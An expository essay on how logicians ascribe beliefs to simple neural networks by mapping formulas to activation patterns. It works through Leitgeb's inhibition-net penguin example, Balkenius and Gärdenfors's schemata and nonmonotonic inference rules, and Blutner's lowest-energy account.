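# Ascribing beliefs to neural networks by mapping formulas to activation patterns

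## Activation patterns, formulas and belief: the background

To ascribe a belief to a neural network is to state, in some language, what the network takes to be true. One precise method, which comes from logic, is to define a small formal language, assign each formula a set of the network's artificial neurons, and count the network as believing a formula whenever all the neurons in its set are active. The logician Hannes Leitgeb used this definition in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* (2003) to connect very simple networks with logics of everyday reasoning, in which a person concludes that a bird can fly and drops the conclusion on hearing that the bird is a penguin.

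The definition raises a mathematical question and a philosophical one. The mathematical question is when the mapping from formulas to sets of neurons is well defined, so that every formula gets a set, logically related formulas get suitably related sets, and the network responds to each set in a definite way. The philosophical question is what makes the activity of the neurons in a set a belief, rather than some other state or no mental state.

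### Units, weights and network states

A unit is one artificial neuron. Its activation value is a number that measures how active it is, and it affects other units through connections, each of which has a strength, or weight. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) describes the influence of one unit on another as the sender's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Activity in the sender raises the receiver's activation if the weight is positive (an excitatory connection) and lowers it if the weight is negative (an inhibitory connection). The receiver adds up these influences, and in many models it turns on only if the total reaches a threshold.

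Suppose that units can only be on (1) or off (0), and that a unit with a threshold of 1 stands for "fire engine". A detector for red things and a detector for large things each excite it with a weight of 0.6. Either detector alone supplies too little to turn the unit on, but together they supply 1.2, which is enough. Now add a detector for brick, with an inhibitory connection of weight −0.5. When all three detectors are on, the total is only 0.7 and the unit stays off, as it should for a large red brick house.

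Any knowledge this small network has lies in its threshold and three weights, not in a stored sentence about fire engines. Smolensky notes that researchers usually regard the weights as encoding a network's knowledge, and training a network mostly means adjusting them. Larger networks often have hidden units between their input and output units. In a feedforward network, activity runs only from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that lead back, so a unit can affect its own later activity through other units.

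The network state is the activity of all the units at one moment. If activity comes in degrees, the state is a list of numbers. If each unit is either on or off, the state can be treated as the set of units that are on, and a network of *n* units has 2ⁿ possible states. An activation pattern is a set of units that may form part of a state. For example, the pattern {red} is present in the states {red} and {red, large}.

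Leitgeb keeps the on/off units but removes most other features, including connection weights. A unit turns on if the outside input activates it or if at least one active unit excites it. An inhibitory connection runs from a unit to another connection, which it blocks. One unit, the bias unit, is on in every state. Leitgeb had shown earlier that an ordinary network with on/off outputs and fixed weights behaves in the same way as some network of this simpler kind.

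### One unit per content, or a pattern over many

The fire-engine unit is an example of the most obvious way to represent things in a network, which is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. The usual caricature of it is the "grandmother neuron", a single brain cell that fires when its owner thinks of grandmother. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things.

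Leitgeb's illustration needs only two units, one that detects red objects and one that detects large objects. A large red object activates both. The network doesn't need a third unit for large red objects, because the pattern for "red and large" is the union of the patterns for "red" and "large" (every pattern also includes the bias unit). The patterns combine by union, even though the set of large red objects is an intersection, because patterns are sets of units and a more specific description requires more units. Hinton and colleagues had made the same observation about distributed representations in general, that more general types take fewer units to encode. For example, all apes might share one subpattern, to which the pattern for chimpanzees adds further units.

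This kind of sharing affects learning. If a network is taught that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights on connections leading out of the active units, and some of those units belong to the subpattern for apes in general. The network will then respond, to some degree, as if gorillas liked onions too. Later examples of apes that dislike onions can undo this.

Sharing can also lose information about which properties belong together. If a small red ball and a large blue box are in front of the two detectors, both turn on, exactly as they do for a single large red object. The state records that something is red and something is large, but not whether the same object is both. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. Their example is two dots on a plane, where the active units give both horizontal and both vertical positions but not how to pair them. Leitgeb's networks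 avoid the problem because their beliefs all concern one object, the thing right in front of the network, which limits what such a network can believe.

The two-detector case is also simpler than most trained networks, because each unit still has its own label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to read English text aloud. Analysis showed that NETtalk had learned one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for consonants and another for vowels, with no single unit for either. A definition of belief that only worked for labelled single units would not apply to such a network, which is one reason to assign formulas to patterns.

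### Stable states

A network's state changes from step to step, so anyone who wants to ascribe beliefs to it has to choose which step to look at. In the fire-engine network, if the detectors for red and large are held on, the state is {red, large} at first, and the fire-engine unit turns on at the next step. After that, the state doesn't change as long as the input stays the same. The network has reached a stable state, which means that its rule for computing the next state returns the same state.

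Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used how a system's state moves to explain content-addressable memory, the retrieval of an item from part of its content. Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone searching memory for an intelligent actor who is also a politician. In a network, the partial description is a partial activation pattern. The units act on one another and fill in the pattern until it is stable, and this stable pattern is the item retrieved. One can think of the weights as many small, fallible inferences from one feature to another, and a stable pattern violates them less than any neighbouring pattern does.

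A network's stable states are therefore often described as its "answers" and its inputs as "questions". The metaphor is reasonable when a network under a given fixed input always settles into the same stable state, wherever it started. Its final state then depends on the input alone, much as the conclusion of an argument should depend only on the premises. Leitgeb calls this state the closure of the input *s*, written Cl(*s*). In the example, Cl({red}) is {red}, and Cl({red, large}) is {red, large, fire engine}. Adding brick to the input removes fire engine, so Cl({red, large, brick}) is {red, large, brick}. Some networks have no closure for some inputs, because their activity cycles forever or because where they settle depends on where they began.

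### Formulas, entailment and facts

The logician's language can be tiny. Let *p* stand for "the object in front is red" and *q* for "the object in front is large". The formulas are *p*, *q* and everything one can build from them with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"), such as *p* ∧ *q* or ¬*p*. This language distinguishes four cases: the object is red and large, only red, only large, or neither. A formula φ entails a formula ψ if ψ is true in every case in which φ is true. So *p* ∧ *q* entails *p*, and *p* entails *p* ∨ *q*, but neither entailment holds in reverse.

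The formula *p*, the fact it describes and the activity of the red detector are three different things. The formula is a string of symbols, which exists whether or not anything red is present. The fact is that the object is red. The activity is an event inside the network. The mapping pairs the formula with the activity, but it does not by itself establish that the activity has anything to do with red objects.

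Sets of units fit formulas with "and" very well. Whenever both units in {red, large} are active, so is {red}, just as *p* ∧ *q* entails *p*. "Or" is harder. If the two detectors and the bias unit are the only units, no set is active exactly when the object is red or large. Such a set would have to be active when either detector is on without the other, so it could contain neither. That leaves the bias unit, which is also on when the object is neither red nor large. The problem with "not" is more immediate, since a set counts as active when its members are on, and ¬*p* seems to require a unit to be off.

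Counting the formulas leads to the same conclusion. Two simple sentences yield infinitely many formulas, but only sixteen that differ in meaning, one for each subset of the four cases. The two detectors yield four sets. Formulas that entail each other, such as *p* ∧ *q* and *q* ∧ *p*, can share a set without harm, but here some formulas with different meanings must share one too. Adding units provides more sets but doesn't determine which set belongs to which formula, so the logician has to lay down rules for the mapping. Leitgeb admits that the rules for "or" and "not" are less clearly motivated than the rule for "and".

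### Occurrent and dispositional belief

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be true, and a person thinks about only a few of their beliefs at once. A dispositional belief is one a person holds without its being active. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of believing that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. An occurrent belief is active now, like the thought that birds are cute in someone watching a sparrow take a dust bath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares the difference to the one between "Corina runs a six-minute mile" and "Corina is running a six-minute mile", since only the first can be true while she is asleep.

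Chalmers suggests looking for a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional attitudes in its weights. Leitgeb similarly treats active patterns as factual beliefs about the present situation. On his account, lasting beliefs of the form "normal birds can fly", which he calls normic, depend on how the whole network is wired.

The two divisions do not match exactly. The sleeper's belief about Paris concerns a particular fact, and the sleeper can have the same belief in mind on waking. Leitgeb's lasting beliefs are all general conditionals, which are reflected in how the network moves from one active pattern to another. To fit the belief about Paris into this scheme, one would have to recast it, perhaps as a tendency to settle into a state that contains the pattern for Paris when the input is the pattern for France's capital.

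Hinton and colleagues say that in a distributed memory, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network. The weights allow the network to re-create the pattern, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has a location of its own. If the sleeper's belief is held in such a memory, then it is not a stored pattern that has yet to be activated. Some stable patterns were never learned and arise only because the weights store several others. Hinton and colleagues call these confabulations and remark that the person remembering may be unable to tell them from real memories.

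### Content and attitude

Belief is one of the propositional attitudes, the states that people report in the form "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". The part after "that" gives the content, a proposition, which is what "snow is white" and its German translation both express. The verb gives the attitude. One person can fear what another hopes for and a third believes. Someone who knows that a state has the content "there has been an earthquake" therefore still needs to know which attitude it is. As Chalmers points out, an AI system that believes a disaster has happened is in a very different state from one that has the disaster as its goal.

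Direction of fit is the usual way to separate belief from desire, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses it to divide belief-like attitudes from desire-like ones. A belief is supposed to match the world, so it is a mistake to believe something false but not to want something that isn't yet true.

Supposing is hard to tell apart from believing. A person who supposes that it is raining, in order to work out whether the match would go ahead, draws many of the same conclusions as a person who believes it, but the believer also takes an umbrella. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly characterises belief by its role in action as well as by its part in reasoning and its response to evidence. Leitgeb's networks take no actions that could reveal the difference. When someone fixes the input at the pattern for "there is a bird", the network moves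 to the same stable state, which Leitgeb describes as a belief, whether one describes the input as perceived or as assumed for the sake of argument.

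## Balkenius and Gärdenfors's four-unit networks

Twelve years before Leitgeb's paper, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, interpreted a network's settling into a stable state as drawing conclusions from its input. A larger input could remove some of those conclusions. They used no formal language, so the premises and conclusions are the activation patterns themselves. Most of their examples are four-unit networks, small enough to work through by hand.

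### Schemata

Psychologists and AI researchers use "schema" for a mental structure that represents a familiar kind of object or situation and fills in what is usually true of it. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues argued that a single unit could not do this because it has no internal structure or default values, and they looked for schemata in the behaviour of whole networks. One of their networks had 40 units for features of rooms, such as having a ceiling or containing a table. A typical kitchen was one of the states the network could settle into, and no single unit stood for kitchens.

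Balkenius and Gärdenfors formalize this idea by defining a schema as a list of activity levels between 0 and 1, one for each unit. The schema α = (α₁, …, αₙ) is present in the network state *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) if *x*ᵢ ≥ αᵢ for every unit *i*. For example, (0.5, 0, 0, 0) is present in the state (0.7, 0, 1, 0) but not in (0.4, 1, 1, 1). A zero means that the unit can have any activity level. If units can only be on or off, a schema is equivalent to the set of units that must be on.

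The conjunction of two schemata, α•β, takes the higher of the two levels at each unit, and the disjunction, α⊕β, takes the lower. For (1,1,0,0) and (0,1,1,0), the conjunction is (1,1,1,0) and the disjunction is (0,1,0,0). The conjunction is present exactly when both schemata are. The disjunction is present whenever either schema is, but it is weaker than "or" because it can also be present when neither is, as in the state (0,1,0,0). Balkenius and Gärdenfors suggest that one can also see the disjunction as a generalisation from two instances that keeps only what they share.

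The complement α* replaces each level αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ. With on/off units it obeys the algebraic laws of classical negation, but it doesn't mean "not α". The complement of (1,1,0,0) is (0,0,1,1), which requires units 3 and 4 to be on but doesn't require units 1 and 2 to be off. Both schemata are therefore present in (1,1,1,1), and neither is present in (0,0,0,0). With graded units, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is its own complement. The complement differs from negation because activity in these networks carries only positive information, about features that are there. Balkenius and Gärdenfors therefore read α* as the observation of everything but α. They mention two possible repairs. One is to let 0.5 stand for no information and lower levels for evidence against a feature. The other is to give each unit a partner whose activity is always 1 minus its own.

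### Settling with the input clamped

Balkenius and Gärdenfors read conclusions off a resonant state, which is a stable state where a small disturbance stays small and eventually dies away. (A pencil balanced on its point has neither property.) They rely on Cohen and Grossberg's 1983 theorem that a large class of networks approach an equilibrium. These networks have symmetric connections, meaning that the weight from one unit to another equals the weight back.

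A network that starts at α may reach a state that does not contain α. Suppose that unit 4 inhibits unit 3 and someone switches both on. The inhibition can turn unit 3 off again, removing part of the input. In Balkenius and Gärdenfors's phrase, a network "does not always believe what it sees". The obvious proposal, that a network concludes from α whatever is present in the state it reaches, would therefore mean that α does not follow from α in such cases.

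They solve this by clamping the input. If *f* is the network's ordinary update rule, the clamped rule is *f*_α(*x*) = *f*(*x*)•α, which raises any unit that falls below its level in α back to that level after each update. The network can add to the input but can't remove any of it. The input is therefore more like a premise, which we take for granted in an argument, than a perception, which we can reject because of other evidence.

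Under the inference relation, α yields β if β is present in the state the network settles into when it starts at α and α stays clamped. The definition depends only on the run that starts at α, so it is more permissive than Leitgeb's closure.

In the first example, α = (1,1,0,0), β = (0,0,0,1) and γ = (0,1,1,0). Unit 2 excites unit 3, and unit 4 inhibits unit 3 more strongly. Balkenius and Gärdenfors give no numerical weights, but +1 and −2 work if a unit turns on when its total input is positive.

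- With α clamped, unit 3 receives +1 and turns on. The network settles at (1,1,1,0), which contains γ, so α yields γ.
- With α•β = (1,1,0,1) clamped, unit 3 receives 1 − 2 = −1 and stays off. The network settles at (1,1,0,1), which doesn't contain γ.

Adding β to the premises removes the conclusion γ, so the inference is nonmonotonic. It is also not transitive, because α•β yields α and α yields γ, but α•β does not yield γ.

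Gärdenfors (1993), in *The Role of Expectations in Reasoning*, explains inferences of this kind by hidden premises. People expect a speaker at a conference not to be red in the face, but if they learn that the speaker is standing on his hands, they expect the opposite. A conclusion follows nonmonotonically from a premise if it follows by ordinary logic from the premise plus as many expectations as are compatible with the premise. Gärdenfors describes the weights of a trained network as an implicit representation of its expectations. In the four-unit network, the connection from unit 2 to unit 3 would be one such expectation, and activity in unit 4 overrides it. The parallel is loose because expectations in the logical account are sentences ranked by strength, and Gärdenfors gives no method for obtaining such a ranking from weights.

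### Cut and Cautious Monotony

If extra premises can remove conclusions, it is fair to ask why anyone should call the process inference. According to Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, the logician Dov Gabbay had asked what minimal conditions a relation must satisfy to count as a nonmonotonic logic, and had proposed three. One is Reflexivity, that α yields α, which clamping guarantees. The others, in the notation of schemata, are:

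- **Cut:** if α yields β, and α•β yields γ, then α yields γ.
- **Cautious Monotony:** if α yields β, and α yields γ, then α•β yields γ.

Both rules are about adding to the premises something that already follows from them. Under Cut, this brings no new conclusions, and under Cautious Monotony, it removes none. For example, if someone concludes from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies and has feathers, then learning that Tweety does fly shouldn't make them drop the conclusion that it has feathers. The first example doesn't break Cautious Monotony, because α does not yield β there.

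Given the properties that follow directly from the definition, the two rules together are equivalent to Reciprocity, the rule that if α and β yield each other, they yield exactly the same schemata. Reciprocity is convenient for testing because one can look for two inputs that yield each other and compare the states the network reaches from them.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors found a network that fails the test. Its connections are symmetric, with these weights:

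- units 1 and 2: +1
- units 1 and 4: +2
- units 3 and 4: +3
- units 2 and 3: −10

Let α, γ, δ and β be the schemata for units 1, 2, 3 and 4 alone, in that order. Suppose again that units are on or off, update together and turn on if their total input is positive. With α clamped, the first step turns on unit 2 (which receives +1) and unit 4 (+2). At the second step, unit 3 receives +3 from unit 4 and −10 from unit 2, a total of −7, so it stays off and the network stays at (1,1,0,1). With β clamped, the first step turns on unit 1 (+2) and unit 3 (+3). At the second step, unit 2 receives +1 from unit 1 and −10 from unit 3, a total of −9, so it stays off and the network stays at (1,0,1,1).

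So α and β yield each other, but α yields γ and not δ, while β yields δ and not γ. The network therefore breaks at least one of the two rules, whatever stable state it reaches with α and β clamped together. If that state contains γ, Cut fails, because β yields α, and α and β together yield γ, but β alone doesn't. If the state lacks γ, Cautious Monotony fails, because α yields both β and γ, but α and β together don't yield γ.

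### What the simulation supports

Balkenius and Gärdenfors attribute the problem to the way the inputs are added together. An excitation of +3 has no effect against an inhibition of −10, and whichever of units 2 and 3 comes on first keeps the other off. They therefore simulated networks with "shunting", which approximates the behaviour of real neurons' membranes. Shunting multiplies excitation by 1 − *x*, where *x* is the unit's current activity, and inhibition by *x*. A unit that receives total excitation *E* and total inhibition *I* settles where (1 − *x*)*E* = *xI*, which gives *x* = *E*/(*E* + *I*). A change in excitation therefore still changes the unit's activity, however strong the inhibition is.

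They gave the failing network's weights to a shunting network and ran it on all 16 on/off inputs. The empty input left every unit at 0. The other fifteen led to four states, which depended only on whether the input included units 2 and 3:

| Clamped units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 or both | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 but not 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
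| 3 but not 2 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.23 follows from the formula because, with units 2 and 4 fully active, excitation and inhibition reach unit 3 in the ratio 3 to 10, and 3/13 is about 0.23. The inputs α and β now lead to the same state, so they have the same conclusions. Both yield the weaker schema (0, 0, 0.71, 0) but not δ in full, because unit 3 reaches only 0.71.

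Balkenius and Gärdenfors write that every shunting network they simulated satisfied Reciprocity, but they don't prove that all such networks do. They believe the reason is that no input can lock out another of opposite sign. Their table also includes only on/off inputs, although the definition allows any level in between. Leitgeb later remarked that this work stated no formal results. That is accurate for Cut and Cautious Monotony, but a little harsh overall, since Reflexivity and a few other properties follow directly from the definition.

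### Blutner's proof for lowest-energy states

Energy also explains why the network fails. Hopfield showed that a network with symmetric weights never moves to a state of higher energy if it updates one unit at a time. For on/off units without thresholds or outside input, the energy of a state is minus the sum of the weights between units that are both on. In the failing network, (1,1,0,1) has energy −(1 + 2) = −3, and (1,0,1,1) has energy −(2 + 3) = −5. With α clamped, the network stops at (1,1,0,1), although (1,0,1,1) also contains α and has lower energy. To reach that state, the network would first have to turn unit 2 off or unit 3 on, and either change raises the energy. Rumelhart and colleagues note that such networks generally find only a locally best state.

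Blutner's *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* (2004) defines inference by the lowest energy overall. A pattern *s* yields *t* if every state with the lowest energy among those containing *s* also contains *t*. Both rules follow. If *s* yields *t*, the lowest-energy states containing *s* are also the lowest-energy states containing both *s* and *t*, so adding *t* to the premises changes neither the final states nor the conclusions. In the failing network, α and β both yield δ under this definition.

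Blutner's units range from −1 to +1, with 0 for no information, so a unit can indicate that a feature is absent as well as present. In his three-unit example, the connection weights are 0.2 between units 1 and 2, 0.1 between units 1 and 3, and −1 between units 2 and 3. When unit 1 is clamped at +1, the lowest-energy state is (1, 1, −1), with energy −1.1, so the conclusion is that unit 2's feature is present. When unit 3 is also clamped at +1, the lowest-energy state is (1, −1, 1), with energy −0.9, and the conclusion is that unit 2's feature is absent.

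Blutner also translates each connection into a weighted default rule. Here the rules are "*p*₁ if and only if *p*₂" (0.2), "*p*₁ if and only if *p*₃" (0.1) and "*p*₂ if and only if not *p*₃" (1). The network's conclusions match those one gets by keeping the set of rules with the greatest total weight that is consistent with the premises. If *p*₁ is the only premise, one keeps the first and third rules and infers *p*₂ and not *p*₃.

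The proof depends on the network reaching its lowest-energy state, which an ordinary Hopfield network often fails to do. Blutner uses the Boltzmann machine, a variant that adds gradually decreasing random noise so that the network can escape from local minima. His match with logic also covers only "and" and "not", gives each simple sentence its own unit and allows no hidden units, so it doesn't cover the distributed representations that made patterns attractive.

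*Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* gives a related account, in which a symmetric network searches for a situation that fits the knowledge in its weights, expressed as sentences with penalties for violating them. Blutner points out that in penalty logic, different sets of sentences can correspond to one network. For example, he compares the single sentence "if *p* then *q*" with the set "if *q* then *p*", "*q*" and "not *p*", giving each sentence a penalty of 1. In each of the four possible cases, the total penalty is exactly 1 higher for the second set than for the first, so the same states have the lowest penalty under both. The network's behaviour determines which conclusions follow, but not which of these sets to ascribe to it as its beliefs.

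### The failure of the rule for "or"

Ordinary reasoning also allows argument by cases. If γ follows from α and γ follows from β, then γ should follow from "α or β". Gärdenfors calls this rule Or in *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*. Balkenius and Gärdenfors show that their networks can break it.

Their counterexample is another four-unit network. Units 1 and 3 each excite unit 4, and unit 2 inhibits it less strongly, for example with weights of +2 and −1. Let α = (1,1,0,0), β = (0,1,1,0) and γ = (0,0,0,1). Clamping either α or β gives unit 4 an input of 2 − 1 = +1, which turns it on, so both yield γ. Clamping the disjunction of α and β, which is (0,1,0,0), gives unit 4 an input of −1, so it stays off and the disjunction does not yield γ.

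The fault is in how "or" is represented, not in how the network settles. Someone who knows that α or β holds knows that unit 1's or unit 3's feature is present, and either would be enough for γ. The minimum of the two vectors discards this information and keeps only unit 2, the only unit that counts against γ. A special case still holds wherever Reciprocity does: if α⊕β yields α, and α yields γ, then α⊕β yields γ. In that case the network has already settled on one of the alternatives, so no argument by cases is needed.

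### Patterns as propositions

Balkenius and Gärdenfors say that α and β are officially schemata, and that they treat them as propositions when they define inference. They compare this to an auction, where a person bids by raising a hand. Similarly, a network may carry out a symbolic inference by passing activity between its units. Gärdenfors later calls this a double interpretation. On his account, one can describe the same vector as a state of activity or as an expression with a grammatical structure, and the network needs no second system to handle symbols.

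Gärdenfors uses the idea against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that connectionist networks lack the structure of thought. Anyone who can think that Abel hits Cain and that Beatrice kisses David can also think that Cain hits David, because the thoughts have parts that recombine. Fodor and Pylyshyn's sample network has one unit for "A and B", another for "A" and a third for "B", and the unit for "A and B" contains neither of the others. Gärdenfors replies that they chose the wrong kind of representation. The schema α•β contains α, so the step from "A and B" to "A" goes from a whole to its part.

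This answers the objection for "and", but not for their own example of Abel hitting Cain and Cain hitting Abel. Taking the higher of two levels gives the same result in either order, so conjunction alone can't distinguish the two. Gärdenfors concedes that the structure is "not very spectacular" and that Smolensky's more complicated vectors can handle asymmetric relations that his can't. He also grants that the causes lie in the activity of the units or the physical processes beneath it, and that the symbolic structures have no causal power of their own, which matters to anyone who thinks that beliefs cause behaviour.

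The auction comparison is also incomplete, because the rules of an auction make a raised hand a bid, and these examples have no equivalent rules. The units do not represent features of anything, so the patterns α and γ are not about anything in particular, even though α yields γ. Leitgeb's mapping makes it possible to say which proposition each pattern expresses.

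## Leitgeb's penguin network: a formula is believed when its pattern is active

Leitgeb's main example is a network with four units and a bias unit, hardly bigger than Balkenius and Gärdenfors's networks. Their patterns yielded one another but weren't about anything, whereas each of Leitgeb's patterns belongs to a formula about the object presented to the network. The simple sentences are *b* ("it is a bird"), *f* ("it can fly"), *w* ("it has wings") and *p* ("it is a penguin"). Given only the input that the object is a bird, the network infers that it can fly, but given the input that it is a penguin, the network infers that it can't.

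### Inhibition nets

This is one of Leitgeb's simplified networks, which he calls inhibition nets. Their inhibitory connections block excitatory connections and never act on units directly. The biological model is presynaptic inhibition, in which one neuron suppresses the signal between two others without acting on the receiving neuron. In the fire-engine network, by contrast, the brick detector directly lowered the fire-engine unit's total input. In an inhibition net, a unit whose incoming connection is blocked can still turn on if another active unit excites it.

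The outside input, *s*\*, is a set of units that stays fixed while the network settles. If the current state is *s*, a unit *n* (other than the bias unit, which is always on) is on in the next state if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *n* belongs to *s*\*.
- Some unit *m* in *s* excites *n*, and no unit in *s* blocks the connection from *m* to *n*.

All units update together. Connections have no weights, so a single unblocked excitation can turn a unit on, and a single active blocker can block a connection. The input can reach any unit, not only those in a special input layer. Inhibition can't turn off a unit that the input holds on, so the input works like the clamped schemata of the previous section.

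Such a network can require two conditions at once, as the fire-engine detector did, with the help of the bias unit and two auxiliary units, *x* and *y*. The bias unit excites *x*, *y* and the fire-engine unit. The red detector blocks the connection to *x*, and the large detector blocks the connection to *y*. If either *x* or *y* is on, it blocks the connection to the fire-engine unit, so that unit ends up on only when both detectors are on. Adding a brick detector that also blocks this last connection keeps the unit off for the large red house. Leitgeb had shown earlier that inhibition nets without loops can compute every function from on/off inputs to on/off outputs.

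### The definition of belief

The interpretation mapping *I* assigns a set of units to each formula. A network believes a formula φ in a state *s* if and only if

*I*(φ) ⊆ *s*,

that is, if every unit in the pattern for φ is on. Other units may be on too. The formula φ is all that the network believes in *s* if and only if

*I*(φ) = *s*.

In that case φ is the network's total belief, and the network believes nothing stronger than φ. One formula is stronger than another if its pattern is larger. The logician Hector Levesque introduced the same notion in 1990 as an operator meaning "all I know is".

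These definitions cover factual beliefs, which Leitgeb divides by their causes. The environment causes perceptual beliefs directly, through the input, and perceptual beliefs cause inferential ones through the network's activity. Both kinds consist of active patterns, and the same definition applies to both.

In the penguin network, the unit *n*₁ excites *n*₂ and *n*₃, and *n*₄ blocks the connection from *n*₁ to *n*₂. There are no other connections. The bias unit has no effect on the others here, so the sets below leave it out. The patterns for the simple sentences are:

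- *I*(*b*) = {*n*₁}
- *I*(*f*) = {*n*₁, *n*₂}
- *I*(*w*) = {*n*₁, *n*₃}
- *I*(*p*) = {*n*₁, *n*₄}

Two rules extend the mapping to complex formulas. The pattern for φ ∧ ψ is the union of the patterns for φ and ψ, and the pattern for ¬φ contains every unit not in the pattern for φ, plus the bias unit. So *I*(¬*f*) is {*n*₃, *n*₄}. This example needs no separate rule for "or", because φ ∨ ψ is equivalent to ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), whose pattern consists of the units that the patterns for φ and ψ share.

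This is how a set of active units can express "not". The network believes that something doesn't fly only if two units are on, so *n*₂ being off is not enough. In the state {*n*₁}, for example, *n*₂ is off, but the network believes only *b*, and neither *f* (that the thing flies) nor ¬*f* (that it doesn't).

### From "bird" to "flies", and from "penguin" to "does not fly"

Suppose the input is the pattern for "bird", {*n*₁}, and the network starts in that state. At this point its total belief is *b*.

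1. At the first update, the input keeps *n*₁ on. Because *n*₄ is off, nothing blocks the connection from *n*₁ to *n*₂, so *n*₂ turns on. So does *n*₃. Nothing excites *n*₄. The state is now {*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃}.
2. The second update gives the same state again, so the network is stable.

The closure of {*n*₁} is therefore {*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃}. It contains the patterns for *f* and *w*, so the network now believes that the bird can fly and has wings.

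With "penguin" as the input, the network starts at {*n*₁, *n*₄}.

1. The input keeps *n*₁ and *n*₄ on. This time *n*₄ blocks the connection to *n*₂, which stays off, while *n*₃ turns on as before. The state is {*n*₁, *n*₃, *n*₄}.
2. Another update changes nothing.

This state contains {*n*₃, *n*₄}, the pattern for ¬*f*, and {*n*₁, *n*₃}, the pattern for *w*. The network believes that the penguin has wings and can't fly. It also believes that the penguin is a bird, since {*n*₁} is part of the input.

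| Formula | Pattern | Believed after "bird"? | Believed after "penguin"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* (bird) | *n*₁ | yes | yes |
| *f* (flies) | *n*₁, *n*₂ | yes | no |
| *w* (wings) | *n*₁, *n*₃ | yes | yes |
| *p* (penguin) | *n*₁, *n*₄ | no | yes |
| ¬*b* | *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄ | no | no |
| ¬*f* | *n*₃, *n*₄ | no | yes |
| ¬*w* | *n*₂, *n*₄ | no | no |
| ¬*p* | *n*₂, *n*₃ | yes | no |

In both final states, the network believes each of the four simple sentences or its negation, although "bird" alone left three of them open. Given "bird", it even comes to believe that the thing is not a penguin.

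The network reaches these final states from any starting point, but it can pass through a contradictory state on the way. Suppose it has settled on "bird" and is in the state {*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃} when the input changes to "penguin". At the next update *n*₄ turns on, but *n*₂ stays on too, because *n*₄ was off in the old state and so didn't block the connection to *n*₂. For one step all the units are on, and by the definition the network believes every formula, including both *f* and ¬*f*. At the following update *n*₄ blocks the connection, *n*₂ turns off, and the contradiction is gone. The definition of factual belief applies even to passing states like this one, but Leitgeb counts only the stable state as the conclusion of an inference.

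### What this network cannot believe

The pattern for "flies", {*n*₁, *n*₂}, contains the pattern for "bird", {*n*₁}. Any state that contains the larger pattern also contains the smaller one, so the network can't believe that something flies without believing that it is a bird. The pattern for "it flies and is not a bird" is the union of {*n*₁, *n*₂} and the pattern for "not a bird", {*n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄}, which is the whole network. The contradiction "it is a bird and not a bird" has the same pattern, so the network can't consistently believe that a bat or an aeroplane flies and is not a bird.

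Wings and penguins are tied to birds in the same way. This is harmless for penguins, since all penguins are birds, and it saves the network from inferring "bird" from "penguin". But the tie is wrong for flight and wings, because not everything that flies or has wings is a bird.

The network also cannot represent a flightless bird that is not a penguin, such as an ostrich, because the pattern for "a bird that does not fly", {*n*₁, *n*₃, *n*₄}, contains the pattern for "penguin". "A penguin that can fly" has the same pattern as "a bird without wings", {*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₄}. If that pattern is the input, *n*₁ turns on *n*₃ and the network settles into a contradictory state with every node on.

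This toy example shows that the network's exceptionless generalisations come from how Leitgeb chose the patterns. "Whatever flies is a bird" would still hold if someone cut every connection in the network, and changing one pattern can remove it without changing any connections. If the pattern for *f* is {*n*₂} instead of {*n*₁, *n*₂}, the pattern for ¬*f* becomes {*n*₁, *n*₃, *n*₄}. The network still concludes that birds fly and penguins don't, but it can also be in a state in which it believes that something flies and isn't a bird.

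Leitgeb's own choice makes the example more distributed, since *n*₁ is part of all four patterns. The distribution is modest, though, because each of the other three units still distinguishes a single simple sentence from "bird".

### Normic beliefs

"Birds can fly" is a different kind of generalisation, because it allows exceptions. Leitgeb writes it as *b* ⇒ *f* and reads it as "normal birds can fly". A network has the normic belief φ ⇒ ψ if and only if, whenever φ is all that it believes, it settles into a state in which it believes ψ. There is exactly one state in which φ is all that it believes, namely *I*(φ), so the condition comes down to

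*I*(ψ) ⊆ *Cl*(*I*(φ)).

In *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022) adopt this definition for weighted networks. They take φ ⇒ ψ to mean that the network classifies φ as ψ, an interpretation closer to machine learning.

φ must be the total belief because the penguin network also believes *b* when the input is "penguin", and it should not then infer *f*. The input "bird" gives *b* ⇒ *f* and *b* ⇒ *w*, and the input "penguin" gives *p* ⇒ ¬*f* and *p* ⇒ *w*. The network also believes *b* ∨ *p* ⇒ *f*, because the patterns for "bird" and "penguin" share only *n*₁, which makes the input "bird or penguin" the same as the input "bird". With no input, only the bias unit is active, so the network does not believe that things are normally birds.

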